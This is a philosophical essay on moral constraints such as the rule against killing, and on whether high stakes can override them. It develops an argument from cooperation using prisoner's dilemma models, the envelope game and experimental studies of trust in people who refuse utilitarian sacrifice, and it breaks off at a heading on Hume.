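# Moral constraints as protectors of cooperation, and whether high stakes can override them

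## What a moral constraint is, and the argument from cooperation

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule against a type of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Most people accept at least a few such rules. Philosophers disagree about what gives them their authority and whether enough good can ever override them. One suggestion is that constraints protect cooperation, because people can live and work together only if they can count on one another not to do certain things, whatever anyone thinks would be best.

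Suppose the elected leader of a democracy is about to cut a health programme that his deputy would keep. The leader has broken no law. A citizen who has read everything written on the subject firmly believes that the cut would cause several thousand deaths and that killing the leader would prevent them. She wants nothing for herself, and she has the means and the opportunity to kill him. Is it morally permissible for her to do so?

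Consequentialists hold that only consequences settle whether an act is right. A consequentialist would want to know more about this case, including the riots, the reprisals and the effect on the next election, but would have no objection if the consequences still favoured the killing overall. On the simplest version of the view, the citizen would do wrong by staying at home. Many people find this hard to accept, and harder still in Transplant, a stock case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) recounts, in which a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and sharing out the organs. If the act has no other morally important consequences, the simple consequentialist must say that the surgeon should do it.

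Deontologists think that some acts are wrong despite their good effects. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that deontologists disagree about how firmly the constraints against such acts hold. Absolutists believe that nobody may ever break certain constraints, and Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held this view about intentionally killing the innocent. Moderate deontologists believe that constraints hold against ordinary gains but give way when enough is at stake, above all when nothing else would avert a catastrophe. Their view is also called threshold deontology, the threshold being the amount of harm averted beyond which one may break the constraint. So an absolutist forbids the citizen to kill even to save millions of lives. A moderate forbids it to save five but accepts that some number would change the answer, and must then explain what that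 number is and why.

### Side constraints and the paradox of deontology

The modern discussion takes much of its vocabulary from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguishes two ways to care about rights. One is to treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimize violations, whoever commits them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives an example of its awkward results, in which an official could punish someone he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate the rights of many more people. The other way is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights, so the official must not punish the innocent man even to stop the mob.

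Nozick's reason was that people are separate. Someone who endures a painful operation for the sake of later health gets the benefit himself, but a person sacrificed for others gets nothing back. As Nozick put it, "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* objects that this might show only that nobody has a duty to sacrifice himself, not that anyone who imposes the sacrifice wrongs him. Nozick's support for the further claim is suggestive but not compelling. He was also undecided about whether side constraints are absolute. In a footnote he raised the question of whether they hold even in the face of "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

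Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), distinguishes *infringing* a right, which is acting against it, from *violating* it, which is infringing it wrongly. In her example, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch while you are out of town. If we break the box and take the drug, we infringe your right but do not violate it, because we do not act wrongly. Thomson argues that you still have a right against us in this emergency, because we would owe you at least an offer to pay for the box and the drug, and it is hard to see why we would if you had no such right. If saving the child required killing you, the child's need would not justify it, because your right not to be killed is far more stringent than your rights over a box.

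Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, applies the words "infringe" and "violate" to constraints as well as rights. If the citizen kills the leader, she certainly infringes the constraint against killing, but it is disputed whether she violates it. An absolutist holds that every infringement is a violation, while a moderate thinks that an act can infringe a constraint without violating it when the stakes are high enough.

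Portmore also gives a stricter test for a constraint than the loose one above. On this test, there is a constraint against a type of act if one may not perform it *even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable*. This feature has bothered philosophers most. In another of Thomson's cases, a villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Thomson thinks it plain that you may not kill Charles, and most people agree with her. We can't explain this by saying that murder is so terrible that its badness outweighs a few lives saved, because refusing to kill Charles leads to five murders instead of one.

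Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, gave the puzzle its classic form by asking how it can be wrong to minimise the conduct that the rule condemns. Philosophers now call this problem the paradox of deontology. Scheffler traced its force to a principle that nearly everyone relies on outside ethics, which he called maximising rationality. It holds that if you want a goal achieved, and one option will certainly achieve it better than another, then other things being equal it is rational to take the better option. A person who hates murder but lets five murders happen rather than commit one seems to violate this principle.

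Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by denying that the consequentialist's comparison makes sense. She argued that when justice forbids an act, we cannot meaningfully ask whether the world containing the act and its results would be a "better state of affairs". Scheffler replied that the puzzle arises without that phrase. It is enough that fewer murders will happen if I act one way than if I act the other, and that it would be preferable if none happened. That seems right, so a defender of constraints has to do more than reject the comparison as meaningless.

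One common defence of moral constraints is that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that this resolves only half of the difficulty. It explains how refusing to kill Charles could be rational, since my aim was never to minimise murders in general, but not how anyone could decently care so much about keeping his own record clean while five other people die. Bruns's own solution, which builds on work by Frances Kamm, appeals to the inviolable status of persons. The argument from cooperation instead appeals to what everybody gains when people can rely on one another to keep the rule. Nozick moved some way in this direction. According to LibreTexts, he sought in later books to explain morality, including the rights he had once simply assumed, by beneficial practices of cooperation that go back to hunter-gatherers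 and beyond.

### A dilemma for people of good will

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model in game theory of how cooperation fails. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (do their part in an arrangement that benefits both) or defect (break it for what they consider a gain). In each cell below, your payoff comes first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
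|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You do better by defecting either way, and so does he. So two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had cooperated.

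In the usual story the players are criminals, each deciding whether to testify against the other, and each cares only about his own sentence. But the dilemma doesn't require selfishness, and decent people would not escape it, because the payoffs stand for whatever the players care about, which can include saving lives.

LessWrong's *Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two doctors in a village with an epidemic. One is more than 99 per cent sure that the disease is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. An official whom both trust takes them into separate rooms and offers each a choice between 5,000 units of treatment for the disease that doctor believes in and 10,000 units for the disease the *other* believes in. If both choose the larger amount, the village gets 10,000 units of each drug. If both choose the smaller, it gets 5,000 of each. If one chooses the smaller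 amount and the other the larger, the village gets 15,000 units of what the first doctor regards as the real cure and none of what the second does. Counted in thousands of units that a doctor thinks will work, the possible payoffs are 15, 10, 5 and 0, which fall in the same order as the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both doctors want only to save the villagers, but if each makes the choice that seems best for the villagers, the village gets half as much of each drug as it could have had.

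The doctors disagree about a fact, but a disagreement about values produces the same structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) gives an extreme example. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure comes from a substance that humanity must share with a being that wants only paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people, mutual defection saves one billion, and defection by humanity alone saves three billion. The high stakes don't change the dilemma, even though they make defecting look like a duty, with a billion lives weighed against a couple of paperclips. If both parties defect, a billion people die whom mutual cooperation would have saved.

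Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, points out that a prisoner's dilemma requires only that the players rank the outcomes differently. Two people who each wanted nothing but the largest joint sum of money could never face one, but a very small disagreement is enough to create it. Tilley imagines a pair of altruists who give the other's gain a weight of 0.55 and their own 0.45. They get $20 each if both cooperate and $19 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets nothing and the other gets $40. Since each would slightly prefer the money to go to the other, both defect and get $19 instead of $20.

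The citizen might have a counterpart who supports the leader she wants dead and believes just as sincerely that the head of her party will cost thousands of lives. Each would most like the other side's leader to die and their own to survive (5). Their next preference is that both leaders live (3), then that both die and the country slides into reprisals (1), and last that only their own leader dies (0). Both citizens mean well, but if each acts on a private estimate of what would be best, both leaders die and the reprisals follow.

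### The argument in steps

The cooperation argument starts from predicaments of this sort. It runs as follows.

1. Lasting cooperation needs people to be safe from one another's private calculations about what would be for the best.
2. Only rules that people keep reliably can give them that safety.
3. If people drop a rule whenever they judge the stakes to be high enough, they do not keep it reliably.
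4. What justifies a constraint is that it makes lasting cooperation possible.
5. So a justified constraint holds against judgements that the stakes are high.

The first two premises are empirical claims about how human beings manage to live together. Evidence from history, psychology or game theory could count against them, such as evidence of societies where locks and police sustain cooperation and people's moral restraint matters little. Premise 3 depends partly on what "reliably" means, but it is also partly empirical. If people almost never judged the stakes to be high enough, a rule with this exception would be nearly as dependable as a rule without it.

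Premise 4 is the moral premise, and it often goes unstated. Without it, the argument would show only that firm rules are useful, and a person could accept that while denying that she does wrong when she breaks one. Facts about cooperation cannot establish premise 4 on their own.

The cooperation argument concludes only that being convinced that thousands of lives depend on killing the leader does not release the citizen from the rule. Traditional absolutism goes further, holding that the killing would be wrong even if thousands of lives really did depend on it. The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, because people can act on the true stakes only through their beliefs about them.

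The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument against assassination in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). It concerns people he calls constraint consequentialists, who try to improve the world by whatever means work best unless those means break certain fixed rules. He argues that they should accept a rule against killing elected leaders, even though bad policy can kill many thousands, because some gun owner will always think a given leader's policies are bad. Without the rule, every leader would face constant assassination attempts, some would probably succeed, and the country would collapse or become a security state.

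Alexander finds two explanations folded together in this. One is that you are wrong about the effects. You expect a better government, and what you would actually get is instability or tyranny. The other grants that you are right. You may be a brilliant forecaster who can see that this particular killing would end in an orderly succession by a superior ruler. But far more people believe themselves to be such forecasters than are, so you should either suspect that you too are fooling yourself or at least recognise that the only stable bright line is one at which everyone stops, the real forecasters along with the deluded ones. (Alexander goes on to ask which other norms bind in this way, and finds that much harder to say.)

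The suspicion of self-deception belongs with the first explanation, since it is another reason to think the forecast is mistaken. Only the point about a stable line is the cooperation argument proper. The difference matters for the citizen. If the objection to her plan is that she is probably wrong about the deaths or the succession, better evidence weakens it and perfect foresight would remove it. But if the objection is that people need a line that all of them can keep, better evidence about this one leader does not weaken it, because everyone else who feels as sure as she does would claim the same permission, and most of them would be wrong.

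## Why high stakes strain cooperation, and why people trust those who do not weigh them

The two doctors with rival diagnoses play their game once, but most people who need to cooperate will meet again and can punish a defector later. The threat of retaliation keeps people cooperating when each encounter matters about as much as the next, but it fails when one matters far more than the rest. If it always worked, it would undermine the first premise of the cooperation argument, because people could be safe from one another's private calculations without any help from morality.

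### How much the threat of retaliation can protect

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. You get T (temptation) if you defect while the other player cooperates, R (reward) if you both cooperate, P (punishment) if you both defect, and S (sucker) if you cooperate while the other defects. In the earlier example, these were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Now suppose the same two people play round after round and both follow a policy called grim trigger. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) defines this policy as cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting.

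Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It falls below 1 if the player is impatient or if the relationship might end. A patient player who sees a 90 per cent chance of another round has a δ of 0.9, gives the round after that a weight of δ², or 0.81, and so on. If you keep cooperating, you get R every time, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

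If you defect now, you get T once and P ever after, because the other player never forgives you:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so the two can cooperate as long as each gives the next round at least half the weight of this one. At a δ of 0.9, well above this threshold, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14, so self-interest is enough to keep them cooperating even if neither has a conscience.

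Now let today's round, and only today's, carry *k* times the usual stakes, and suppose that both players know this before they move. Defecting today gains you k(T − R). It still costs you what it always did, the difference between R and P in every later round. Cooperation therefore survives only while

k(T − R) ≤ δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

At a δ of 0.9 this becomes 2*k* ≤ 18, so *k* can be at most 9. If today matters ten times as much as an ordinary day, cooperating is worth 57 and defecting 59, so two people who have dealt honestly with each other for years will both defect. Greater patience raises the limit but doesn't remove it. At a δ of 0.99, *k* can be at most 99.

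High stakes do not make cooperation harder here if they are equally high in every round. Multiplying the payoffs of *every* round by a thousand leaves the condition on δ unchanged, because T − R and T − P grow by the same factor. Two governments that always bargain over thousands of lives can cooperate on the same terms as two neighbours who lend each other tools. Cooperation is strained when the stakes rise in one exceptional round, because the gain from defecting grows but the future payoffs that defecting would forfeit do not. A player's choice also depends on the *k* she believes in. If a citizen thinks that this leader matters a thousand times more than any politician before him, nothing she could lose later will be enough to deter her from defecting, whether or not she is right about him.

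The players could protect their ordinary dealings by agreeing to overlook any defection in the rare rounds when *k* is above 9 and to carry on as usual afterwards. But they would need to agree on which rounds those were, and the problem arose because they estimate the stakes privately. If defecting means killing someone, the overlooked rounds may also contain most of the harm that the players wanted protection from.

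There is some evidence that people cooperate less as the stakes rise. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) examined *Golden Balls*, a television game show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma, often for very large sums. Contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake, in both absolute and relative terms. They played only once, so this doesn't test the formula above, but in a way the result is more worrying. A purely selfish player in a single round has no reason to cooperate for any sum, so people who cooperated for small amounts must have had some motive other than fear of the next round, perhaps decency or the wish to look decent on television. That motive also weakened as the stakes rose.

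People other than the victim can retaliate, even after a murder, by refusing to cooperate with the offender once they hear what happened. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, examined 1,048,576 "moral systems", each of which combines a rule for how to treat people in good or bad standing with a rule for deciding who is in good standing. A cluster of 1,024 systems was both highly cooperative and very hard for rival strategies to invade. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with the good and defect against the bad, and they judge others to be good exactly when those others act as the judges' own rule of conduct prescribes. The most robust systems add contrition, so that someone in bad standing cooperates to make amends and then returns to good standing.

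Peña and colleagues keep the payoffs the same from round to round, but one round with higher stakes can give betrayal the higher total payoff. Suppose a contrite community has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A member who betrays someone gets 5, then gets 0 in the next round for cooperating while others shun her, and after that is back in good standing. Her total for the two rounds is 5, compared with 6 if she had behaved well. If only the first round's stakes are doubled, betrayal brings 10 and good behaviour 9. The limit on *k* is 1.5 here instead of 9 because the community forgives her after one round of shunning, however large the betrayal.

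Muhammad and Joseph also raise a doubt about the ordinary rounds. Being ready to retaliate takes memory and effort, and a player whose partner never defects never uses that readiness. If staying ready lowers a player's payoff even slightly each round, two grim-trigger players are no longer in equilibrium, because either could do better by switching alone to a policy of always cooperating, though this would leave him defenceless. Other arrangements can sustain cooperation when the reduction is small, but they begin with a spell of mutual defection that serves as a kind of password, and they too break down if the players can revise their strategies midway.

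### The envelope game

A partner who ignored the size of the stakes would be safe to deal with even in an exceptional round. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) try to explain why we value such people. They give the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. You are impressed if she agrees at once, but you trust her a little less if she first asks how many pages it has, even if she then says yes. To explain this reaction, they devised the envelope game, which has two players, whom we will call the actor and the partner. Each round has four steps.

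1. Chance puts a note in an envelope that gives the size of the actor's temptation to defect. It is low with probability *p* and high with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The actor decides whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects. She can fit her choice to the temptation only if she has looked.
4. The partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

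The payoffs in a single round are as follows, with a set of numbers to work with.

| What the actor does | Actor gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | *a* = 1 | *b* = 1 |
| Defects when the temptation is low | *L* = 2 | *d* = −20 |
| Defects when the temptation is high | *H* = 30 | *d* = −20 |

Suppose the temptation to defect is low with probability *p* = 0.9 in each round, and the relationship continues after each round with probability *w* = 0.9. Defecting always gives the actor a higher payoff in that round, but it harms the partner so much that he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low. He gets *b* = 1 when the actor cooperates and *d* = −20 when she defects, so his expected payoff per round with such a partner is *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* = 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

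Suppose the partner's policy is to leave if the actor looks. If she never looks and always cooperates, she can expect a + wa + w²a + …, which comes to a/(1 − w), or 10. If she opens the envelope, he will leave at the end of the round whatever she does next, so she may as well defect and take what is there. On average that is worth pL + (1 − p)H, or 4.8. So cooperating without looking is an equilibrium when

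a/(1 − w) ≥ pL + (1 − p)H.

An actor who looks every time, and whose partner leaves only if she defects, will sometimes find the high temptation in the envelope. She will cooperate even then only if the relationship is worth at least as much, so the condition is now a/(1 − w) ≥ H. This fails because the relationship is worth 10 and the high temptation is worth 30. An actor who doesn't look can still be relied on because her choice depends only on the average temptation, which is less than the relationship is worth.

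This kind of trust breaks down if *H* rises above 82, because the average temptation then exceeds 10 and the actor does better by defecting without looking than by cooperating without looking. It also breaks down if *w* falls to 0.5, because the relationship is then worth only 2, less than the average temptation of 4.8. In two other cases, the partner has no reason to care whether the actor looks. If *H* is below 10, she would cooperate even after looking. If he loses only 5 when she defects, he can expect to gain 0.4 a round even from an opportunist, so he will stay with her. Finally, there is always a bad equilibrium in which the actor always defects and the partner always leaves, since neither can do better given what the other does.

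The largest temptation that the relationship could survive rose from 10 to 82 when the player didn't look in the envelope, but 82 is still a limit. Someone who knew that the envelope might hold a prize of a million would do better to defect without opening it. So the envelope game supports a very firm rule in a world where very large temptations are rare, but not a rule that holds however large the temptation.

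People don't have to work out these equilibria to reach them. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread, starting from 10,000 random mixtures for each of 50 values of *a*. The populations settled into the equilibria that the formulas predict. People might similarly learn or evolve a feeling that looking at the stakes is wrong. They suggest that this is why some trade-offs are taboo. For example, the longer a person considers selling a child, the worse observers think of him, even if he finally refuses.

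### The game played once, and what the citizen already knows

In the repeated game, the equilibrium requires an actor who has once looked to defect ever after, although a real person who looked and found a small temptation would probably go on cooperating. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) avoids this problem with a version that lasts a single round. The partner sees whether the actor has looked and must decide whether to stay or leave before she acts. If he leaves, both get nothing. When the temptation is low, the actor does better by cooperating even if she knows it is low, so only a high temptation threatens cooperation.

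In the main example, cooperation gives each player 4. Defecting gives the actor 1 when the temptation is low. When it is high, the actor gets 5 by defecting and the partner loses 10. The outcome depends on how often the temptation is low.

- If it is low less than a quarter of the time, the partner leaves. Defecting blind would pay the actor more than 4 on average, so he can't trust her whether she looks or not.
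- If it is low between 25 and about 71 per cent of the time, she doesn't look, he stays, and she cooperates.
- If it is low more often than that, he lets her look and accepts an occasional betrayal.

If *p* is 0.4, a partner who stays with an actor who has looked can expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4, so he leaves. An actor who hasn't looked can expect 3.4 from defecting and 4 from cooperating, so she cooperates and her partner is safe. Hilbe and colleagues also found that this arrangement is most likely when the actor's biggest temptations coincide with the partner's biggest losses. That fits political killing rather well, since the victim loses his life when the killer thinks there is most to gain.

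In both versions, though, the actor cooperates partly because she doesn't know what she is giving up. The citizen does know, or thinks she does, because she has read everything written on the health programme and can't unlearn it. The surgeon in Transplant also knows that five lives are at stake. We want both of them to see the stakes and still refuse, which is a stronger trait than the one in the model. It is closer to the economist Robert Frank's older idea that emotions such as love commit people to acts they would not choose if they coolly considered their interests. Hilbe and colleagues point out the weakness of Frank's account, which is that evolution might produce people who display the emotion and then defect when it suits them. Their own model requires only that nobody can look at the stakes while seeming not to. But a moral constraint has to hold even after someone has seen the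 stakes, so anyone who bases it on trust faces Frank's problem too.

### Two surgeons

The stronger trait is easier to see in a variation on Transplant. You need an operation in a city that is short of organs, and you can choose between two surgeons with equally good records. Neither has ever killed a patient for organs, and neither expects to. One finds murdering a patient unthinkable. The other has considered it and decided against it, because he would probably be found out and the scandal would cause more deaths than the organs would prevent.

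Most people would surely choose the surgeon who finds murder unthinkable. The calculating surgeon could kill you because of a single mistake, but this one would first have to abandon most of his morality. Suppose the calculating surgeon reckons that killing you would save a net four lives and that exposure would lead to 400 deaths, because frightened patients would stay away from hospitals. He will then spare you as long as he thinks the chance of exposure is above one per cent. If he wrongly estimates that it is lower, he will kill you. Worse, he might kill you without making any mistake, because on a quiet night with no witnesses the chance might really be half of one per cent, and then by his own standards he ought to kill you.

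If patients can tell the calculating surgeon from his colleague, they will go to the colleague, and the calculating surgeon will do less good than he could have done. So a consequentialist who cares about saving lives may have a consequentialist reason to become a person who would never consider murder, if he can manage it. The change must be thorough, because patients still won't trust him if they suspect that a good enough argument could talk him out of his new scruples. But the reformed surgeon will then refuse to kill even when killing really would be for the best. How far he should change depends on how much trust he would gain and how often such cases arise.

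### Experiments on whom people trust

Psychologists have tested the intuition behind the two surgeons, mostly with variants of the trolley problem. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. For convenience, researchers call people who refuse to sacrifice the one "deontologists" and people who accept the sacrifice "consequentialists" or "utilitarians". But as Everett and Kahane (2020) remark, most people don't reach moral judgements by applying a theory, and sacrificing one to save many is only one of the ways utilitarianism departs from common morality.

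Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, began by showing 195 Americans the answers of two other people to the footbridge case. One had said that it is better to save five lives than one, the other that killing is simply wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the person who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, with effect sizes of 1.1 and 1.07. (These figures, and those below, are values of Cohen's *d*, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large.)

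Participants risk nothing by rating someone, so the later studies used a trust game. The participant gets some money and may send any part of it to another person. The experimenter multiplies what she sends, and the other person returns as much or as little as he likes. Sending a lot makes sense only if she expects him to be fair. The table shows the share of the money that participants sent to each kind of person, and the percentage of participants who would rather have played with the person who refused to kill.

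| Case | Participants | Sent to the one who refuses | Sent to the one who accepts | Effect size | Prefer the one who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 | 80% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 | 74% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 | 65% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) | no clear preference |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 | 41% |

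In the trapdoor case, Adam, the man on the bridge, drops the stranger onto the track by flipping a switch, without touching him. People still trusted the person who refused, so a dislike of physical violence can't be the whole explanation. The preference vanished in the switch case, where Adam diverts the trolley onto a side track and it kills one worker, whose death does nothing to save the others. In a larger study with 740 participants, 70 per cent preferred the person who refused in the footbridge case, but 64 per cent preferred the person who would divert the trolley in the switch case. In the soldier case, a wounded man begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death by the enemy, which the commander can prevent only by killing him. Participants sent more money to the person who approved of the killing.

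This result partly supports the cooperation argument. People do distrust those who would use someone's death as a means to save others, which is what the citizen has in mind. But they don't reward rigid obedience to a rule against killing. In the soldier case, the person who called killing wrong whatever the consequences was rated more moral but still got less money. Participants seem to value respect for the person who would be killed, and following a rule with humane exceptions shows that respect at least as well as following a rule without any.

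In another of these studies, which bears on the two surgeons, Everett and colleagues told 292 participants that the other person had found the decision either very easy or very difficult. Participants judged people who accepted the sacrifice to be more moral if they had found the decision difficult, with an effect size of 0.55. A consequentialist who agonises over the decision apparently gets some credit for feeling the force of the constraint he is about to break. But participants didn't clearly trust such people with more money, since the difference in the trust game was not significant.

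Two later projects studied the willingness to sacrifice people separately from another part of utilitarianism, the demand to count everyone's interests equally. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four studies with 2,086 participants. Participants consistently preferred people who rejected harming one to save many, trusted them with more money, and favoured them for a range of social roles. Impartiality mattered less, and its effect depended on the role. In one case, a grandmother wins $2,000 and can spend it on repairing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Participants preferred friends and spouses who put family first, but did not have that preference for political leaders.

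*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 23,929 people in 22 countries, recruited in late 2020. Each participant read about a leader's position on a dilemma from the pandemic, such as whether young patients should get scarce ventilators before old ones, or whether a country should keep its medicines for its own citizens. Of these participants, 17,591 rated how much they trusted the leader. In a second test, 12,638 voted on who should handle a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could embezzle some of it. On both measures, leaders lost trust when they endorsed sacrificing some people for the benefit of others, but gained it when they showed concern for the general good by endorsing equal treatment of everyone's welfare, at home or abroad.

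The open-science group FORRT's replication record, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists one replication of the 2016 studies, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and counts it a success. The serious challenge to the basic finding came later, when the same two researchers worked with Chandrashekar on *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023). They registered their method, and a journal accepted it before they collected any data. They recruited 1,400 people and analysed the answers of 930. Most of those excluded had failed a comprehension question that the researchers later thought confusing, but the main results were the same with everyone included. Each participant played eight trust games with partners who had judged a case in a military hospital, where gas is leaking into a room of three or ten patients and a doctor can divert it into a room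 with one soldier. The case had 32 versions, which varied details such as whether the gas was deadly or merely painful and whether the doctor was to blame for the leak.

Trust depended mainly on whether the participant agreed with the partner, and the details made little difference. Participants who would divert the gas themselves sent about 2.7 more credits out of ten to partners who would also divert it than to partners who refused. Participants who would refuse sent about 1.5 fewer credits to partners who diverted it than to partners who also refused. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so on average they trusted the utilitarians more. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that earlier work found a general preference for deontologists largely because it relied on cases like the footbridge, in which most people are deontologists themselves.

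Agreement alone may not explain whom people trust. In several of the 2016 studies, participants who would have pushed the stranger showed no preference for others who would, and in one they expected more money back from the person who refused to push. But when Bostyn and colleagues reanalysed a pilot study, they found that participants favoured those who agreed with them in the footbridge case too, and they note the same pattern in later work by Everett's group. The safest reading is that both effects exist and that agreement is often the stronger.

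If so, the evidence supports a different version of the cooperation argument from the one that the case of the two surgeons suggests. Perhaps people find it easiest to rely on those who share their rule, whatever the rule is. Similarly, in the successful moral systems of Peña and colleagues, members counted as good exactly those who acted as they themselves would have. A firm constraint against killing would then protect cooperation because nearly everyone holds it. In a society where most people accepted killing for the greater good, people might instead distrust someone who refused to do it.

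The experiments also provide little evidence about very high stakes. The footbridge case weighs five lives against one, and the hospital case goes no higher than ten. Within that narrow range, Bostyn and colleagues found that a larger benefit made people trust utilitarians slightly more. These studies don't show how people would regard someone who refused to kill one person to save a hundred thousand. Also, the stranger on the footbridge is a bystander, whereas the leader in the citizen's case is about to sign the order the citizen wants to stop.

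### From trust to morality

The envelope game is about temptation in the everyday sense, where the actor stands to gain at her partner's expense. Hoffman and colleagues say that we want politicians to ignore the costs and benefits to themselves, such as the effect on their chances of re-election, but to weigh carefully the costs to us, such as the number of people who would die in a war. The citizen seems to be doing what they recommend, since she wants nothing for herself and is counting other people's lives.

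The model can be extended to cover her if the actor's payoffs stand for the lives she believes she would save and the partner's payoffs stand for his own safety. The inequalities still hold, because they don't depend on what the payoffs measure. Knowing that her motives are pure doesn't make her intended victim any safer. But the evolutionary half of the explanation is harder to apply to her. Strategies spread in the simulations because they bring material rewards to those who follow them, and a person who refuses to kill for the general good has not given up any material reward.

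Trust also depends on what other people can see. Hoffman and colleagues argue that deliberation leaves traces, such as a slow answer, a stammer, wider pupils or a revealing question. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people pay attention to a wrongdoer's intentions when the likely benefits, including better coordination in future, outweigh the effort and social risk. Colleagues and spouses can judge each other's thinking tolerably well in these ways. But the citizen reads alone, and the leader has never met her. If nobody can tell that she is weighing whether to kill him, she loses no trust by doing it. He also can't walk away from her, as the partner can in the game. He can only treat everyone as a possible assassin and hide behind guards, which is the security state that Alexander predicts. So in politics the argument can't rest only on trust in individuals,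 because the leader has to rely on a rule that strangers in general keep.

Refusing to weigh the stakes may harm others even when it earns trust. Hoffman and colleagues draw this conclusion about laws that forbid taboo trade-offs, such as bans on euthanasia. They call such laws socially suboptimal because their advocates gain a reputation for principle while society bears the harm. This conclusion seems hasty, since the partner in their own game benefits from the actor's reliability in every round. But the game has only two players, so its payoffs leave out third parties such as the five patients who die because the surgeon won't kill a sixth person.

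Even if we admire people who refuse to weigh lives because such people made good partners for our ancestors, it would not follow that they are right to refuse. A consequentialist could even use this explanation to defend his view. If we would feel horror at Transplant whether or not killing the patient was wrong, because the feeling made people attractive partners, then the horror is poor evidence that the killing is wrong. The online textbook chapter *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* takes roughly this position. It concludes that the science of morality cannot show utilitarianism to be correct but can cast doubt on some of the intuitions against it.

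People would rather be friends with a grandmother who spends $2,000 mending her grandson's car than with one who spends it protecting strangers from malaria, because a friend who puts you first is useful to you. But hardly anyone would conclude that the car matters more than the strangers. If the refusal to kill for the greater good is different, and deserves our loyalty as well as our liking, the reason must come from a moral argument about what people owe to those who rely on them.

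## Does a rule's usefulness make breaking it wrong?

A society does well if its members can count on one another not to kill. It doesn't follow that you must refrain from killing in a particular case where it would do more good. The fourth premise of the cooperation argument, that constraints are justified because they make lasting cooperation possible, has to connect the benefit to society with the individual's duty, and philosophers have tried several ways to make that connection.

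A version of Transplant tests every view that explains the wrongness of killing by the harm it does to cooperation. A surgeon, operating at night, could save five patients by killing a traveller who has no family or friends and using his organs. She can make his death look like an ordinary complication, and nobody will suspect her. Afterwards she will take a pill that erases her memory of the night, so the killing won't harden her or make it easier for her to kill again. No real surgeon could be sure of all this, but stipulating it removes every effect on other people's trust. Anyone who holds such a view must find some other fault with the killing or accept that the surgeon may go ahead.

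### Hume on single acts and whole schemes

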